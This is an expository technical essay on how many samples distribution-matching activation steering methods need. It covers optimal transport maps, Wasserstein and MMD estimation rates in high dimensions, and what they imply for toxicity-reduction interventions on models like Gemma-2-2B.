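# Sample complexity limits on distribution-matching safety interventions in high dimensions

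## What distribution-matching steering estimates, and the argument against it

Activation steering changes a language model's output by editing its activations while it runs, and leaves its weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes at each layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers have used steering to reduce toxic output and to raise the share of truthful answers, and it takes far less computation than further training.

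The simplest form of steering adds the same vector to every activation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) gives the difference of means as the standard example, which is the average activation of wanted texts minus the average activation of unwanted texts. Other methods use whole distributions. Running many toxic sentences through a model and recording one activation per sentence at some layer gives a set of points that can be treated as draws from a source distribution P. Non-toxic sentences give draws from a target distribution Q. A distribution-matching method looks for an edit that turns P into Q, so that later layers receive activations like those harmless text produces. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, called Activation Transport.

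The statistical objection to distribution-matching steering is that developers fit the edit on tens to hundreds of texts, while activations have thousands of coordinates. General theorems imply that samples of this size provide very little information about a distribution in so many dimensions. How far those theorems apply to steering depends on what the method has to estimate.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that toxic and non-toxic activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, differ in spread as well as in mean, which is one reason to match more than the mean. Suppose one coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on toxic text, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 on non-toxic text. Nearly all non-toxic values lie between 0 and 6. Adding 3 to the toxic values corrects their mean but leaves them running from about −3 to 9, so some land where non-toxic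 values almost never do. Mapping each toxic value x to x/2 + 3 corrects both the mean and the spread.

P and Q also depend on how one reduces a text of many tokens to a single vector. Activation Transport averages over the tokens, while several earlier methods use only the last one. When Rodríguez and colleagues compared the two on Gemma-2-2B, using the last token cut toxicity slightly more, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53.1 to 48.5 percent. Averaging lowered it to 51.9 percent. The developer's choices therefore partly determine the distribution of toxic activations, and different choices lead to different estimation problems.

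### Maps, couplings and distances

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another. It goes back to Gaspard Monge's 1781 question of how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. For example, suppose that activations have one coordinate, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability for toxic texts and 2 or 3 with equal probability for non-toxic texts.

A transport map from P to Q is a function T such that if X is a random draw from P, then T(X) is a random draw from Q. Mathematicians write this as T#P = Q and call Q the pushforward of P under T. Here x + 2 is a transport map, and so is 3 − x, which sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 2.

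A map cannot split the mass at a single point. If every toxic text had the value 0, and non-toxic texts were evenly divided between −1 and 1, no map could turn the first distribution into the second, because it would have to send 0 to both −1 and 1. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) uses this example to motivate couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution with P and Q as its marginals. It specifies how much mass goes from each source point to each target point, using up all of P and filling all of Q. Couplings always exist. In the two-point case, one coupling sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, another sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 2, and a third splits the mass at each source point evenly between the two targets.

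The Wasserstein distances measure how far apart P and Q are by the cost of the cheapest coupling. W1 is the smallest achievable average distance moved. W2 uses squared distance and takes a square root at the end:

W2(P, Q)² = min ∫ ‖x − y‖² dγ(x, y), where the minimum runs over all couplings γ of P and Q.

In the two-point case, all three couplings move mass an average distance of 2, so W1 is 2 and all three achieve it. The average squared distances are 4, 5 and 4.5, so W2 is the square root of 4, which is also 2, but only the coupling that keeps the points in order achieves it. W2 also gives more weight to rare, long moves. If P and Q differ only in that 1 percent of the mass must move ten units, W1 is 0.1 and W2 is 1. This difference matters for safety work because a small share of texts with very abnormal activations may be what a developer worries about.

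Of all the maps that turn P into Q, the optimal transport map has the smallest average squared displacement. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), which applies the framework to refusing and complying with requests, presents this map as attractive for steering because it is the "least disruptive" edit that aligns the two distributions. Yann Brenier proved that if P has a density and both distributions have finite variance, there is exactly one optimal map (up to sets of probability zero under P), and it is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function is a function that never decreases, so the optimal map keeps points in order and sends each percentile of P to the same percentile of Q. The map x/2 + 3 from the bell-curve example is optimal because it is the derivative of the convex function x²/4 + 3x.

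With more coordinates, the theorem rules out many maps that also turn P into Q. Let P be a round bell-shaped cloud in the plane and Q the same cloud moved three units to the right. This shift is the optimal map. Rotating the cloud a quarter turn about its centre before shifting it also turns P into Q exactly, because the cloud looks the same after rotation, but individual points may travel a long way. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman, 2025) states that when both distributions have densities, any transport map consists of a shuffle that leaves P unchanged, followed by the optimal map. In a language model the shuffle would be harmful, because an activation also encodes what the sentence is about, so a map could match the distributions perfectly and still scramble the content of every text.

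Brenier's density condition is an idealization here. Texts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so their activations form a discrete set and, strictly speaking, P has no density. If the activations occupy only some of the available directions, P does not have a density even approximately. This possibility also affects which dimension is relevant.

### What a few hundred texts reveal

A developer cannot observe P and Q directly and has only n toxic and n non-toxic texts. The plug-in approach replaces P and Q with the empirical measures, which put weight 1/n on each observed activation. Optimal transport then becomes a matching problem, in which each toxic text gets its own non-toxic partner so that the sum of squared distances is as small as possible. The matching defines a map only on the observed toxic texts, so it has to be extended to new texts, for instance by copying the displacement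 or the destination of the nearest observed text.

Statisticians judge such estimates by their worst-case error, because even a useless estimator can do well in a favourable case. One that ignores the data and always returns the uniform distribution is perfect whenever the truth is uniform. The minimax rate is the speed at which the best possible estimator's worst-case error over a stated class of distributions falls as the sample size n grows. For bounded data, the worst-case expected squared error of a sample mean falls in proportion to 1/n in any dimension, so four times the data halves the error itself. Chewi and colleagues contrast this with estimating a whole distribution in W1 distance, where in three or more dimensions d the error falls only as n to the power −1/d. Halving it then takes 2 to the power d times as much data, about a thousand times as much for d = 10, a growth known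 as the curse of dimensionality.

Language models have far more than ten coordinates. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives the width of each layer as 2,304 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 3,584 for the 9-billion and 4,608 for the 27-billion. Rodríguez and colleagues edit the normalization layers of Gemma-2-2B at 52 places, for a total of 119,808 coordinates.

The fitting sets are small by comparison. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) fitted the toxicity intervention in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The earlier Activation Transport paper reports using hundreds of samples, with 700 sentences per side to make a model write about a given concept.

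Two points span a line, three span a plane, and 1,400 points span at most 1,399 dimensions. A layer of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so with 700 toxic and 700 non-toxic texts, all the observed activations have the same value along at least 905 directions. With 32 texts per side, there are at least 2,241 such directions. The sample contains no information about how the two distributions vary along them. That would do no harm if real text did not vary along them either, but the sample alone cannot show whether it does.

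### The argument in four premises

Put together, these facts suggest an argument against distribution-matching steering:

1. The intervention needs the population map or the population distance, that is, the one for all toxic and non-toxic text of the relevant kind.
2. Without further structure, estimating either of them to a fixed accuracy takes a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension.
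3. The dimension that counts is the width of the activation vector.
4. Error in the estimated map makes the model's behaviour unreliable.

If all four hold, steering fitted on a few hundred texts is unreliable. At a width of 2,304, halving the error would require multiplying the sample size by a 694-digit number, so no realistic amount of extra data would help.

The argument for needing population quantities is that a safety intervention has to work on texts that nobody has collected yet. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) is consistent with this argument, since it first defines steering as transport between the full undesired and desired distributions and only then turns to the finite samples that developers observe. But this requirement may be too strict. Chewi and colleagues show that the average squared error of an estimated map is an upper limit on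 the squared W2 distance between the steered distribution and Q. The rotated cloud shows that the map's error can be large even when the distributions match perfectly. So a method might match the distributions tolerably well with a map that is far from optimal. It might also reduce toxicity without coming close to a match, if moving activations along one relevant direction is enough.

Chewi and colleagues observe that a hypothesis test based on W1 is designed to detect every possible difference between two distributions and, as a result, has little power against any of them. A test that compares only the means misses every other kind of difference but detects shifts in the mean very accurately. A steering method that matches less of the distribution may likewise need much less data.

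Chewi and colleagues conclude from the exponential sample size that Wasserstein distances are "unsuitable for statistical applications of moderate dimension", and 2,304 dimensions is well beyond moderate. But this conclusion depends heavily on the qualifier "without further structure". The lower bound comes from artificial distributions of scattered point masses, and the same book describes assumptions and modified distances that reduce or remove the curse of dimensionality. Whether language model activations satisfy any of those assumptions is an empirical question.

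The premise about width looks to me the most exposed of the four.

If every activation, toxic or not, lay on a single line through the 2,304-dimensional space, the transport problem would be one-dimensional and a few hundred texts would be plenty. Real activations are not that simple, but they may vary substantially along far fewer than 2,304 directions. The number of these directions could differ between models, layers and kinds of text.

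There are reasons to expect map errors to damage behaviour. Activation Transport fits each layer's map on activations already altered by the maps at earlier layers, so errors can build up. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier methods, which tune maps one layer at a time without accounting for their effect on later layers and cause unintended shifts on new text. Rodríguez and colleagues themselves call a map fitted on hundreds of samples a rough approximation. They expect it to be worst in the tails of P, where samples are scarce, and when suppressing a concept they leave any value outside the observed range unedited. However, an error in a direction that has no effect on later layers would not change the output.

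These interventions appear to work despite the argument against them. Activation Transport, for example, cut measured toxicity on Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 7.5. Perhaps one of the argument's premises fails for the methods used in practice. An average toxicity score may also be a weak test of reliability, since it can fall sharply while behaviour on unusual prompts remains erratic.

### Estimation error and approximation error

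Rodríguez and colleagues, who developed Activation Transport, accept much of the argument. They cite the curse of dimensionality as a reason for using very simple maps, which treat each coordinate separately and only rescale and shift it. Apple's web article *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, which shares the paper's title, says that a multi-dimensional and possibly non-linear map "would require a prohibitive amount of data". The researchers also wanted maps that take little memory to store and are fast to apply, and the paper's discussion of limitations attributes the same simplifications to compute and memory alone.

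Developers who restrict the kind of map they fit trade estimation error for approximation error. Estimation error is the gap, due to a finite sample, between the fitted map and the best map of the chosen kind. Approximation error is the gap between that best map and the true optimal one, and it remains even with unlimited data. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe choosing a class of maps as balancing the two errors, since a richer class can come closer to the true map but usually needs more data to fit well. The number of values to fit shows roughly how much the classes differ in richness. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a constant shift has 2,304 values, a rescaling and shift of each coordinate has 4,608, and an optimal affine map that lets coordinates interact has about 2.66 million.

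In the bell-curve example, suppose a developer uses a constant shift where the true map is x/2 + 3. Even the best shift, adding 3, has an average squared error of 1 because it leaves the spread uncorrected. This is the approximation error. Estimating the shift from n texts per side adds an expected squared error of 5/n (the variance of 4 for toxic text plus the variance of 1 for non-toxic text, divided by n). This estimation error is about 0.16 with 32 texts per side and about 0.007 with 700. Even at 32 texts, then, most of the error comes from the kind of map, and allowing the map to rescale would reduce the error far more than collecting more texts.

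## How many samples a Wasserstein distance needs

A constant shift in one coordinate is easy to fit from 32 texts per side because it is a single number. A Wasserstein distance is sensitive to every feature of two distributions, and the sample size it needs depends heavily on the dimension. The sample size also depends on whether a developer wants to approximate P by a sample, estimate how far P is from Q, or only test whether P and Q differ, because these tasks have different rates.

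### Approximating one distribution

Let P be a distribution on the unit cube in d dimensions, and let P_n be the empirical measure of n independent draws from it. For the least favourable P, the expected W1 distance between P_n and P is of order

- n^(−1/2) when d = 1,
- (log n / n)^(1/2) when d = 2,
- n^(−1/d) when d is 3 or more.

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved upper bounds of this kind that hold for every sample size, with a slightly larger logarithmic factor at d = 2. Their bounds also cover unbounded distributions with enough finite moments.

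Chewi and colleagues prove the upper bound by building a coupling of P_n and P in stages. No coupling on the unit cube moves mass further than the diagonal, which has length √d. Now cut the cube into 2^d cubes of half the side. If P_n and P put equal mass in each small cube, all the mass could stay inside its own small cube and would travel at most √d/2. In practice some cubes have too much mass and others too little, so the coupling matches as much as it can within each cube and sends only the surplus across. Repeating this inside the small cubes, J times in all, gives

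W1(P_n, P) ≤ √d · (S_1 + S_2/2 + S_3/4 + … + S_J/2^(J−1)) + √d/2^J,

where S_j is the sum of |P_n(C) − P(C)| over the 2^(dj) cubes C of side 2^(−j).

The number of draws that land in a cube C is binomial, so the expected value of |P_n(C) − P(C)| is at most √(P(C)/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected value of S_j is at most √(2^(dj)/n). Going down one level multiplies this limit by 2^(d/2) and halves the distance the surplus has to move, so each level contributes 2^(d/2 − 1) times as much to the bound as the level above.

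In one dimension this factor is about 0.7, so the coarsest level dominates and the total is of order n^(−1/2). In two dimensions the factor is 1, so all levels contribute equally. There are about log n levels, so the argument gives (log n)/√n, which is slightly too large. Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Gábor Tusnády found the correct rate with a more delicate argument.

In three or more dimensions, the contributions grow with each subdivision, so the finest level dominates. It is best to stop subdividing when there are about as many cubes as draws. The cubes then have side about n^(−1/d), and both parts of the bound are of order √d · n^(−1/d). At finer scales, most cubes contain no draws, and the sample gives almost no information about how P spreads its mass among them.

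A volume argument shows that the empirical measure cannot converge faster than n^(−1/d) in W1 when P is uniform on the cube. Consider a ball of radius r around each of the n sample points. If the balls' total volume is at most one half, then at least half of P's mass is further than r from every sample point. Any coupling must move that mass at least r, so W1 is at least r/2. The volume of a ball is proportional to r^d, so r can be as large as a constant times √d · n^(−1/d). The argument holds wherever the n points lie, so choosing them carefully instead of at random would not improve the rate.

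A lower bound for one kind of estimator does not rule out better estimators of another kind, so the minimax bound needs a separate proof. Chewi and colleagues place 2n point masses of equal weight in the cube, group them in pairs, and move a quarter of one point's weight to its partner in each pair. The n draws give half an observation per point on average, which is too little to show which member of a pair is heavier. Every estimator therefore gets many pairs wrong for some choice of the directions in which weight is moved, and its expected error is at least (2n)^(−1/d)/16.

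Some distributions are easier. In an example from Fournier and Guillin, P is split evenly between two points, and the error falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension because only one proportion has to be estimated.

When a mean is estimated from n samples, the expected squared error shrinks as 1/n in any dimension, though it is larger in higher dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions (independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1), it is d/n. With d = 2,304, the width of a Gemma-2-2B layer, that is 3.3 for 700 samples and 0.33 for 7,000.

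### What the rates mean at realistic sizes

Setting n^(−1/d) equal to 0.1 gives n = 10^d, which is 1,000 samples for d = 3 and 10 billion for d = 10. With d = 2,304 and the 700 samples per side used in the larger steering experiments, n^(−1/d) is 0.997, compared with 1 for a single sample.

These figures leave out the constants, which can matter as much as the rate. The upper bound of Chewi and colleagues is proportional to √d · n^(−1/d), where √d is the length of the cube's diagonal. When n^(−1/d) is 0.997, the bound gives little information beyond the fact that both distributions lie in the cube. Some constants are much larger: one step in the proof by Fournier and Guillin has a factor of 3 · 2^(1 + d/2), which has 348 digits at d = 2,304. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022) derives explicit constants for this reason, remarking that applied scientists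 need them.

The lower bounds vary just as widely. Chewi and colleagues' bound for the uniform distribution, with the constant 1/(108d), is 0.000004 at this width and sample size. Using the exact volume of a ball in the volume argument gives 5.8, over a million times more. The minimax lower bound on the error is only 0.06, in a cube where two random points are about 20 apart. Placing the point masses at random corners of the cube raises this bound to about 2.

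The rate proves that collecting more texts would barely improve the worst case, but it does not by itself prove that an estimate from 700 texts is bad. Finding the size of the error requires working out a particular case.

### Estimating the distance between two distributions

The plug-in estimate of the distance between P and Q is the distance between the two samples. By the triangle inequality, its error is at most W(P_n, P) + W(Q_n, Q), which is again of order n^(−1/d). This is only an upper bound, and the estimate could still be accurate when the samples approximate P and Q poorly, because the two approximation errors might cancel.

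For W2 the errors do partly cancel. Manole and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs*, proved that the plug-in error falls as n^(−2/d) for bounded distributions in five or more dimensions, provided that P and Q are a fixed distance apart. A pure shift shows why. If Q is P moved by a vector z, the squared W2 distance between the two samples is the sum of

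- ‖z‖², which is the true squared distance,
- a term proportional to the sampling error of the two means, which falls as n^(−1/2),
- the squared W2 distance between two samples from the same distribution, which is of order n^(−2/d).

Converting an error in the squared distance into an error in the distance means dividing by roughly 2‖z‖, which cancels the gain when z is small. *Minimax rates for estimating optimal transport distances with vanishing separation* (Kato and Wang, 2026) gives the general trade-off. For a true W2 distance of at least δ and more than four dimensions, the best possible worst-case error is the smaller of n^(−1/d) and n^(−2/d)/δ, up to logarithmic factors. The faster rate is gone once δ is as small as n^(−1/d). This is a problem for steering because an intervention that works well brings the steered distribution close to Q, where the distance is hardest to measure.

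Even the faster rate, n^(−2/d), is slow. At d = 10, it takes 100,000 samples to bring this factor down to 0.1, and at d = 2,304 with 700 samples it is still 0.994.

Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, proved that no estimator does much better than the plug-in in the worst case. For any estimator of the Wasserstein distance W_p from n samples in d > 2p dimensions, some pair of distributions on the unit cube gives an expected error of at least a constant times (n log n)^(−1/d). At d = 10 and n = 700, this expression is 0.43, compared with 0.52 for n^(−1/d).

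The lower-bound proof spreads somewhat more than n log n points through the cube. With n samples, no test can reliably tell whether a distribution on these points is nearly uniform or differs from uniform in at least a quarter of its mass. Its Wasserstein distance from uniform is small in the first case and comparable to the spacing between points in the second, so any estimator must be wrong by about that spacing in one of them. The constant in the bound depends on the dimension d in a way the theorem does not specify. The bound also assumes no structure in the distributions, and the same paper proves much faster rates for distributions that differ only along a few directions.

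### Two samples from the same distribution

Let P and Q both be the standard Gaussian in 2,304 dimensions, so that the true Wasserstein distance between them is 0, and draw 700 points from each. The difference between a point from one sample and a point from the other has 2,304 coordinates, each with variance 2. Its squared length is therefore close to 4,608, and its length is close to 68. Lengths vary so little in this many dimensions that the points in nearly all of the 490,000 pairs are between 64 and 72 apart.

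The W2 distance between the samples comes from the pairing with the smallest average squared distance. Since no point has a near neighbour in the other sample, the best pairing reduces the distance only from 68 to about 66. The result is about 67 with 32 points per side and still about 64 with a million. But the two sample means are only 2.6 apart with 700 points per side.

The table keeps P as the standard Gaussian and varies Q. The measured values are approximate and assume 700 points per side.

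| Q | True W2 | Measured W2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same Gaussian | 0 | 66 |
| The Gaussian shifted by 10 | 10 | 66.5 |
| Each coordinate +1 or −1 at random | 30.5 | 66 |
| Every point at the Gaussian's mean | 48 | 48 |

One possible correction is to subtract from the measured value what two samples of the same distribution would give. This works well for the shift, because the squared distances differ by 100, the square of 10. It fails for the random signs. They have the same mean and variance as the Gaussian, and the best pairing gives the same distance as if Q were Gaussian, so the corrected distance is 0 when the true distance is 30.5. A plot of a single coordinate would show the difference immediately, so the sample contains information that the plug-in distance does not reflect.

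The wrong estimate also varies little from sample to sample. Niles-Weed and Rigollet show that for distributions such as the Gaussian, the random variation of an empirical Wasserstein distance is of order 1/√n in any dimension. Here its standard deviation is at most about 0.05. A developer who repeated the measurement on new texts would get 66 again, and might mistake the agreement for accuracy.

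Real activations are not standard Gaussians. If most of their variance lies in a few directions, two samples will contain closer pairs and the bias will be a smaller part of the measured distance.

### Testing whether two distributions differ

Because the bias is stable, the measured distance can still be used to test whether two distributions differ. A permutation test pools the two samples, shuffles the labels many times, and checks whether the original distance is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. In the Gaussian example, a shift of 10 raises the measured W2 by about 0.7, more than ten times its random variation, so 700 samples can be enough to detect a difference even though they are too few to measure its size.

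A test based on W2 is weak because it measures every kind of difference between the distributions at once. Shifting the mean by 1 changes the measured W2 by less than 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. A test on the sample means would detect the same shift easily, because it raises the expected squared distance between them from 6.6 to 7.6, and the squared distance has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

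In the worst case, the smallest difference that the W1 permutation test reliably detects depends on how fast the empirical measure converges, according to *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026). In high dimensions, that difference is of order n^(−1/d).

Other tests detect smaller Wasserstein differences. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy*, divide the space into cells at several resolutions, compare how the two samples fill the cells at each resolution, and combine the results. This takes fewer samples than estimating the mass of every cell, because a test can use the pattern of repeated hits even when most cells are empty. *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Earth Mover's Distance* (2009) cites a lower bound of about k^(2/3) samples for distinguishing two unknown distributions on k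 cells. A test with n samples can therefore handle at most about n^(3/2) cells, each n^(−3/(2d)) wide. Chewi and colleagues report that a separation of n^(−2/d) is enough if one of the distributions is known in advance.

Ignoring constants, detecting a separation of 0.1 at d = 10 takes about 10 billion samples with the W1 statistic, 5 million at the rate n^(−3/(2d)), and 100,000 when testing against a known distribution. At d = 2,304 and n = 700, all three rates are above 0.99, so even the better tests give no useful worst-case guarantee.

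### Maximum mean discrepancy

Another way out is to replace the Wasserstein distance with one that is easier to estimate. The best-known candidate is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 beyond a distance set by the width σ. With X and X′ drawn from P, and Y and Y′ from Q,

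MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each of two distributions, P and Q, to the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only if P and Q are equal, and it is also the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over a class of very smooth functions. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the same maximum taken over a far larger class, all functions whose slope never exceeds 1.

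MMD² avoids the curse of dimensionality because it is made of averages. Chewi and colleagues prove that for a kernel with values of at most 1, the expected MMD between P_n and P is at most 1/√n in any dimension, which is 0.038 for 700 samples. Tests based on MMD can detect a separation of order n^(−1/2). *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) proves the same rate for a distance averaged over one-dimensional projections.

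But MMD can be tiny even when the distributions are far apart, as the examples in the table show. Chewi and colleagues warn of this lower sensitivity. With σ = 1, two points that are 68 apart have a similarity of about 10^(−1000), and the true MMD between the Gaussian and any shifted copy of it is below 10^(−274), which is too small for any realistic sample to distinguish from 0.

A common remedy is to set σ to the typical distance between points, here 68. The shift of 10 then gives an MMD of 0.11, well above the sampling error. But the random signs give an MMD of about 0.00002, and the 1/√n bound only becomes that small with more than two billion samples. The dimension no longer affects the error, but it has made the MMD itself smaller. A wide kernel responds mainly to differences in mean and overall spread, so MMD is good for detecting those differences but poor for ruling out others.

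### Certifying an intervention with a measured distance

A natural way to evaluate a distribution-matching intervention is to steer toxic texts and measure how far their activations are from those of non-toxic texts. This measurement is uninformative on the texts used for fitting, because a plug-in map that sends each toxic text to its non-toxic partner has a measured distance of exactly 0 on them, whatever it does to other texts.

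When the texts on both sides are new, the wrong intervention can have the lower measured W2 distance. Suppose the non-toxic activations follow the standard Gaussian of the example. An ideal map produces exactly that distribution, and its measured W2 is about 66. A map that sends every activation to the non-toxic mean scores better, at 48, even though it erases everything that distinguishes one text from another. MMD with σ = 68 ranks the two maps correctly, giving about 0.03 for the ideal map and 0.22 for the collapsed one. At a minimum, a reported W2 distance needs a baseline measured between two separate sets of non-toxic texts, and a result well below that baseline is a warning sign.

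A useful certificate would show that the steered distribution is within some tolerance ε of Q. A test for equality does not establish this, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small. Equality is also the wrong standard, since no real intervention reproduces Q perfectly. Chewi and colleagues report that distinguishing a W1 distance below ε from one above 2ε again requires a separation of n^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, so the cell-based tests lose their advantage when the goal is certification.

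Such a certificate needs many samples because it is a strong guarantee. If the W1 distance is at most ε, every function with slope at most 1 has nearly the same average on steered and on non-toxic activations. Developers may need this for only a few functions, such as the score of a particular toxicity classifier. For one score between 0 and 1, the difference in averages between 700 steered and 700 non-toxic texts has a standard error of at most 0.027 at any width. However, this comparison does not test properties that developers did not score.

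Rare failures remain a problem for every method here. Lee and colleagues note that Wasserstein testing is impossible on unbounded spaces without further assumptions, because a very small share of the mass can make the distance large if it lies very far away, and a sample will usually miss it. Scoring a chosen property has a similar limit. If an intervention fails badly on one text in a thousand, a test set of 700 texts has about an even chance of containing no such failure.

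## How many samples a transport map needs

A Wasserstein distance is a single number. A steering intervention needs a map, which has to give a destination for every activation, including those of texts that nobody has collected. Statisticians judge an estimated map T̂ by its risk, the average squared gap between T̂ and the optimal transport map T₀:

R(T̂) = E ∫ ‖T̂(x) − T₀(x)‖² dP(x).

The integral averages over new source activations, and the expectation E averages over the random samples behind T̂.

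### Map error and distribution mismatch

A small risk guarantees that the steered distribution is close to Q. Applying T̂ and T₀ to the same random toxic activation X gives a coupling of the two distributions. The integral in the risk is the average squared distance between T̂(X) and T₀(X), and the squared W2 distance between the distributions is at most this average.

The converse fails because a map can rearrange P onto itself and then apply T₀, as with the rotated cloud. This decomposition is called Brenier's polar factorization.

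Let P be the standard Gaussian in 2,304 dimensions, and let Q be the same Gaussian shifted by a vector z of length 10, so T₀ adds z. The table compares five edits.

| Edit | Squared W2 distance from Q afterwards | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Add z | 0 | 0 |
| Leave x unchanged | 100 | 100 |
| Send x to the mean of Q | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Replace x with a random draw from Q | 0 | 4,608 |
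| Send x to z − x | 0 | 9,216 |

The reflection z − x matches the distributions perfectly, because the Gaussian is symmetric, and has the largest error of all.

What a safety intervention has to preserve determines which of the two quantities it needs. If the steered activations follow Q exactly, anything later layers compute from them has the same average as on non-toxic text, so matching the distribution should be enough to reduce the rate of toxic output. Replacing each activation with a random draw from Q would also reduce it, but the model would then respond to some other text instead of the user's. An intervention that has to remove toxicity and keep the subject must also control where each activation goes, which cannot be checked by comparing distributions.

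A small map risk is a stricter requirement, but perhaps not exactly the right one. It keeps steered activations near T₀(x) on average, and T₀ moves activations as little as possible. That small moves also preserve meaning is an assumption about the language model, which can't be tested using transport theory. A map far from T₀ might preserve meaning just as well.

*Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps* (Hütter and Rigollet, 2019) cites a partial converse, due to Luigi Ambrosio, for maps T that turn P into Q exactly. If T₀ never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor, the average squared gap between T and T₀ is at most a constant times the extra squared distance that T moves the mass. In the example, the constant is 1. The reflection moves activations by an average squared distance of 9,316 when 100 would be enough, and the difference of 9,216 is its error. A map that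 matches Q exactly with little unnecessary movement is therefore nearly optimal. Estimated maps rarely match Q exactly, so the result does not apply to them directly.

### The nearest-neighbour estimator

The simplest estimator of T₀ uses the plug-in matching of the two samples and sends each new activation to the partner of its nearest source sample. The resulting map is constant on each of n cells, one around each source sample.

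The method has no settings to tune. Nearest-neighbour regression usually has to average over many neighbours to cancel noise, but Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that one neighbour is enough here because the matching's systematic error is typically larger than its random error. Averaging would only increase the systematic error.

If used for steering with 700 texts per side, this map would send every toxic text to one of 700 recorded non-toxic activations. In the Gaussian example, a new activation is about 65 from the nearest source sample, and that sample is about 66 from the target sample it is paired with, once the shift is removed. The new activation is therefore sent to a nearly unrelated destination, with an average squared error of about 4,600, no better than a random draw from Q. Copying the nearest sample's displacement instead of its destination lowers the error only to about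 4,200.

Adding the difference of the two sample means gives an average squared error of 6.6 on the same data. The example favours this method because the true map is a shift. But it shows that 700 texts can be enough to estimate a map well even when the nearest-neighbour estimator fails.

### When the optimal map is stable

Balakrishnan and Manole (2025), in *Stability Bounds for Smooth Optimal Transport Maps and their Statistical Implications*, proved that a good approximation of P and Q is enough for a good approximation of the map, provided that T₀ is regular. T₀ is the gradient of a convex function φ₀. They require φ₀ to be strongly convex with constant λ and smooth with constant L, which for the map implies

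λ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖T₀(x) − T₀(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

So T₀ may neither crush distances nor stretch them without limit. Now let P̂ and Q̂ be any approximations of P and Q, and let (X, Y) be a random pair from the optimal coupling of P̂ and Q̂. Then

E‖Y − T₀(X)‖² ≤ (L/λ) · W2(Q̂, Q)² + L² · W2(P̂, P)² + 2L · W2(P̂, P) · W2(Q̂, Q).

When λ = L, the right side is the square of W2(Q̂, Q) + L · W2(P̂, P). Errors in the target pass through unchanged, and the map stretches errors in the source by a factor of L.

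The proof is short if the developer knows P and has to approximate only Q. Define a penalty for sending x to y,

D(x, y) = φ₀(x) + φ₀*(y) − ⟨x, y⟩,

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the dot product and φ₀*(y) is the largest value of ⟨x, y⟩ − φ₀(x) over all x. The penalty is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when y = T₀(x). Smoothness makes it at least ‖y − T₀(x)‖²/(2L), and strong convexity makes it at most ‖y − T₀(x)‖²/(2λ).

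The first two terms of D have the same average under every coupling of P and Q̂. The optimal coupling has the largest average dot product, so it has the smallest average D. Another coupling sends x to T₀(x), then matches T₀(x) to Q̂ with the smallest possible mean squared distance. Its average D is at most W2(Q̂, Q)²/(2λ), so the same bound holds for the optimal coupling. The lower bound on D then gives E‖Y − T₀(X)‖² ≤ (L/λ) · W2(Q̂, Q)².

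Only the true map has to be regular. Earlier two-sample bounds also required the fitted map to be smooth, which is hard to guarantee.

When P̂ and Q̂ are empirical measures, the theorem bounds the error at the observed source samples. At a new activation x, the error also includes the change in T₀ between x and its nearest sample, which is at most L times the distance between them. Balakrishnan and Manole assume that P has slightly more than four finite moments and puts no positive mass on any single point. The average squared distance to the nearest sample is then of order n^(−2/d), and no sample's nearest-neighbour cell has more than about (log n)/n of P's mass. In five or more dimensions, the squared W2 error of an empirical measure is also of order n^(−2/d), so the risk of the nearest-neighbour estimator is at most of order n^(−2/d) · log n.

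In the Gaussian example, λ and L are both 1, and the W2 distance between each empirical measure and its distribution is about 66. The theorem therefore bounds the average squared error at the observed samples by about 17,000. This bound is too loose to be useful, since even the reflection has a smaller error.

The constants λ and L can be far from 1. For distributions with bell-shaped densities, Balakrishnan and Manole derive them from the densities' curvature. If the standard deviations of two Gaussians range from 0.1 to 10 across directions, the formula guarantees only λ = 0.01 and L = 100, which makes both L/λ and L² equal to 10,000.

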